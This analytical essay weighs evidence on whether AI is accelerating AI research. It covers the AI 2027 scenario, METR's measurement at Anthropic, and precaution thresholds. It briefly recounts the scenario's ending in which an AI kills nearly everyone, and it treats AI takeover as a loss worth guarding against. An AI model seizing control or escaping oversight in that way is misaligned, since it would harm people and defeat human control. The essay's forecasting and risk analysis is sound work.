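Suppose test scores, revenue and the amount of code that AI writes all rise faster than expected, and each has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the ratios gives 27, which would raise a probability of 4.45% to 56%. But the three may share a cause, as the AI results in the 2022 tournament did, and multiplying would then overstate the evidence.

Suppose one very good new model has a 60% chance of appearing under the fast scenario and 20% under the slow one, and all three indicators rise whenever it appears. Once the first indicator rises, we know the model exists, so the other two add no evidence. The correct combined ratio for all three is 3, and the probability is 12%.

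In practice, the indicators overlap only partly. The evaluator can take them one at a time and estimate how likely each is under both scenarios, given everything already counted. A second indicator with a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own might have a ratio of only 1.3 once the first is counted. It is better to look for indicators with separate causes, such as a developer's test scores and the number of working robots on building sites.

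### How *AI 2027* has fared

The scenario *AI 2027* contains many dated claims that evaluators can check. Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story about an invented American company, OpenBrain. Clumsy AI assistants appear in mid-2025. By early 2026, AI makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In March 2027 its systems become better programmers than any human. By September it has an AI that is a better researcher than any human and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The story has two endings. In one, the company races against China and its AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control. Both endings include an enormous boom driven by robots, so the running example would very probably come true in either.

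The forecasters grade the scenario with a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. If the scenario had a test score rising from 40% to 80% in a year, and the real score rose to 60% that year, the multiplier would be 0.5. They combined the quantities they could measure and put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's for 2025 and about 75% in August 2026.

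These figures give a rough way to shift the story's dates. In the story, the superhuman researcher arrives 29 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would take about 45 months, until the end of 2028, and at 75%, about 39 months, until mid-2028. But a single multiplier assumes that every later step is delayed in proportion. If the research feedback loop needs some minimum level of ability to start, progress at 75% of the pace could delay it only a little, or the loop might never become strong enough.

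The grading is useful because the forecasters published claims precise enough to be proved wrong and admitted that progress was slower than in their scenario. But they chose the quantities themselves, and a different selection would give a different average. The years graded so far are also the least distinctive part of the scenario. Someone who expected AI to remain a normal technology could have predicted better test scores and higher revenue for 2025 and 2026, so getting those roughly right is weak evidence about the extraordinary events forecast for 2027. The scenario also has no probabilities attached, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

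The forecasters' dates moved later and then earlier. At publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. By November 2025 he was saying "around 2030", and corrections to the timelines model had also moved Lifland's dates later. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that it would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

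Changing a forecast is not a fault in itself. Forecasters who use evidence well should revise in both directions, and they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should have made it already. A predicted date that slips by one year every year would suggest a bias, but this record doesn't show that pattern. The size of the revisions does suggest that the dates were less certain than they looked.

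### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The November revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier. The assessment's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall estimate is that the pace on well-specified tasks doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised its researchers.

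The result depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate how fast it later improved, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' models.

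METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but they thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's account that the advances behind Claude Mythos Preview, the company's biggest jump, came without significant help from AI. That account rests on interviews with the people involved, and Anthropic admitted that it could not substantiate it in public. So METR's guess is that AI now sustains a pace that other causes helped to start. That is possible, but it doesn't explain what became of those original causes.

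Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls on the company's chat system, where users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. In a survey on AI use published in May, METR (2026) had found that people typically reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used code output instead of self-reports. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and he calculated from this that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the quality and wordiness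 of the code had not changed, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

Anthropic's redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. In a statement that ETV Bharat prints in full, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly because the details were commercially sensitive.

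Readers can't see much of the evidence, so they have to rely on METR's conclusion. Suppose METR had a 90% chance of concluding that AI was the main cause if it was, and a 40% chance if it wasn't. The conclusion would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.25, however convincing the hidden evidence was to the people who saw it. METR took no payment and openly criticised the redactions, which are reasons to trust it. But its staff disagreed about what the evidence meant, and their view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", but Anthropic does not appear to have published it by early December.

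How surprising the news was depended on what a person already believed. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he made only minor changes because he had already expected something similar. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and then 1.7 with Haiku 5.5. METR's 1.9 was higher because it included unreleased models. All three figures are readings of the same index at one company, so anyone who had already taken account of the 1.7 learned little from the 1.9.

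### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubled pace of AI progress implies a far larger change in how researchers work. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as from better algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for other causes. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. The easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings her very uncertain estimate to about 10 times.

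The answer changes a lot within METR's own range. Suppose that algorithms normally provide 60% of progress and AI causes 80% of the acceleration. Before any allowance for easy ideas running out, Cotra's steps give:

| Total speed-up | Part due to AI | Speed-up of algorithms | Speed-up of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 13 |

Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak support, because METR put so little trust in the staff figure and her method could also have produced 2. An earlier essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, went in the opposite direction, from engineers working 1.6 times as fast to an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.2. Cotra's steps, run backwards from 1.6, give almost the same answer, so the two estimates differ because of different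 beliefs about the facts, not the formula.

She then extrapolates that if the research feedback loop meets no obstacle, superintelligence will arrive within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, and it depends on the loop being strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues had concluded that it was not yet that strong.

Lifland and colleagues reached a similar date by several methods. They took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). The company in *AI 2027* reaches that speedup five months later, so by this measure the world was ahead of the scenario in November. In August, the same forecasters had put the overall pace at 75% of the scenario's, but that estimate combined many quantities, while the November comparison used only one.

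The forecasters extended the recent trend in AI's research ability and got July or September 2027 for the arrival of the superhuman researcher. They got late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks, and mid-2028 by extending the self-reported gains. When they kept only the runs of their own simulation that matched METR's reading, the median was February 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028.

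The agreement among the four methods is less impressive than it would be if they were independent. They all use data from Anthropic over roughly the same period, and most of them would give later dates if AECI exaggerated real progress.

The simulation has a further problem, which Lifland and colleagues admit. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November at under 4%. Keeping only the runs that match the reading assumes that the model is right and something unlikely happened, but the model or the reading could be wrong. Suppose someone had 80% confidence in the model, which gave the reading a 4% chance, and 20% in another account, which gave it a 20% chance. Their confidence in the model should then fall to 0.032/0.072, or 44%. A forecaster should therefore rely less on the model after November, including on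 its date of February 2027. The forecasters looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

### Minutes or days

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam replied with data from inside two other companies, OpenAI and Google, which have published how often their systems succeed at real research tasks of different lengths. He finds that the systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks that last about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for vague instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

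Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks with generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. That leaves a factor of three or four unexplained for the test-based estimates. A constant gap would also matter less than its size suggests. A hundredfold difference is about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years if task lengths double every four months. The more important claim is that from June to October, OpenAI's real task length grew far more slowly than forecast. If that continues, the gap will widen and the dates in 2027 will be badly wrong.

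Even if AI were doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, the tasks it completes with 80% success at OpenAI might still be only minutes long. People tend to give AI harder work as it improves, which holds the success rate down. A researcher can also gain a lot from an assistant that fails half the time if the failures are easy to spot, and Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from assistance. Naam's data are therefore only weak evidence against METR's measurement. They are better evidence against a superhuman researcher in 2027, since that system would have to work without people to catch its mistakes.

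Even if Naam is right and AI remains poor at messy work, AECI could still have risen 1.9 times as fast, because it covers tasks that a computer can grade. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. The index therefore can't settle the dispute, but a published series on real tasks at Anthropic would help.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together.

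If inputs are the main cause, progress should slow when spending levels off, and companies that spend similar amounts should speed up by similar amounts however much they use AI. If AI is the main cause, progress should stay fast through a year of flat budgets. Nobody has been able to observe such a year yet, because budgets keep growing. The two causes also overlap, since better AI brings in revenue that pays for the inputs.

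### How far to move

An evaluator can revise the running example, again with invented numbers. METR's reading might have had a 60% chance under the fast model and a 30% chance under the slow one. The 30% is fairly high because AI also improves under the slow model, and because inputs or flaws in the index could produce the same reading. The ratio of the two chances is 2, which raises the weight on the fast model from 10% to 18% and the overall probability from 4.45% to 7.7%. If the ratio for Naam's data is 0.7, the weight then falls to 13% and the probability to 5.8%.

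This is a much smaller change than the one Lifland and colleagues made, mainly because they were forecasting a different event. The 10% weight came from three steps, and November's evidence concerns only the first two, whether research can accelerate and whether AI will do nearly all of it by 2029. Even if both became certain, the weight would rise only to 50%, because the third step, physical work, would still be uncertain. The chance of 30% growth by 2031 would then be about 20%. An evaluator who gives AI only a 10% chance of spreading in time under the fast model would raise their estimate from 1.45% to about 1.8% on November's evidence. News about robots, factories and hospitals could change that estimate much more than another report from an AI company.

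### Acting before the answer is known

Someone deciding on a precaution needs to know whether the probability is above the level at which the precaution pays for itself. If it costs 1 and fully prevents a loss of 50, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 1/50, or 2%. In general,

threshold = cost / (loss × share of the loss prevented)

A precaution that prevents only 40% of the loss has a threshold of 5%. The probability compared with that threshold has to be the probability of the loss itself, such as mass unemployment or an AI takeover, not the probability of 30% growth.

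With a threshold this low, most precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary. Out of 100 separate cases, each with a 4% chance of disaster, about 96 would be false alarms. Taking the precautions would still be right, because they would cost 100 and prevent losses of 200. But false alarms make people less willing to listen. If half of them came to ignore the warnings and the precautions prevented only half the loss, the benefit would fall to 100 and only equal the cost. A low threshold also rewards exaggeration, because raising an honest estimate from 1% to 3% is enough to reverse the decision.

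Waiting for a signpost can lead to a smaller average loss than acting at once, if the signpost is reliable and arrives in time. In the 4% case, suppose a warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing next year if the disaster is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. Someone who acts only after the sign takes the precaution 22% of the time but is unprepared for 40% of disasters. The average loss is 0.22 from precautions plus 0.80 from missed disasters, or 1.02, slightly worse than the loss of 1 from acting now. If the chances were 90% and 10%, the average loss from waiting would be only 0.33. Missed disasters make up most of the loss, so a signpost that rarely misses is worth more here than one that rarely raises a false alarm.

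People who agree on a threshold in advance can't move it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic has such a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to Cotra's summary, the company crosses it when it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

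The rule proved hard to apply near the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it already had.

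A trigger works better with a margin for error. Suppose the measured speed-up has a typical error of 0.3. If the true figure is exactly 2, half of all measurements will fall below 2. A measurement of 1.5 still leaves about a 5% chance that the true figure is above 2. If a 2% chance is enough to justify a precaution, a company that waits for a measurement of 2 will act too late. It should either set the trigger lower or have to show that the true figure is safely below 2. The agreement should also name the measure, the response and someone outside the company to take the measurement, because a developer that would have to slow down has a reason to prefer a result of 1.97 to 2.
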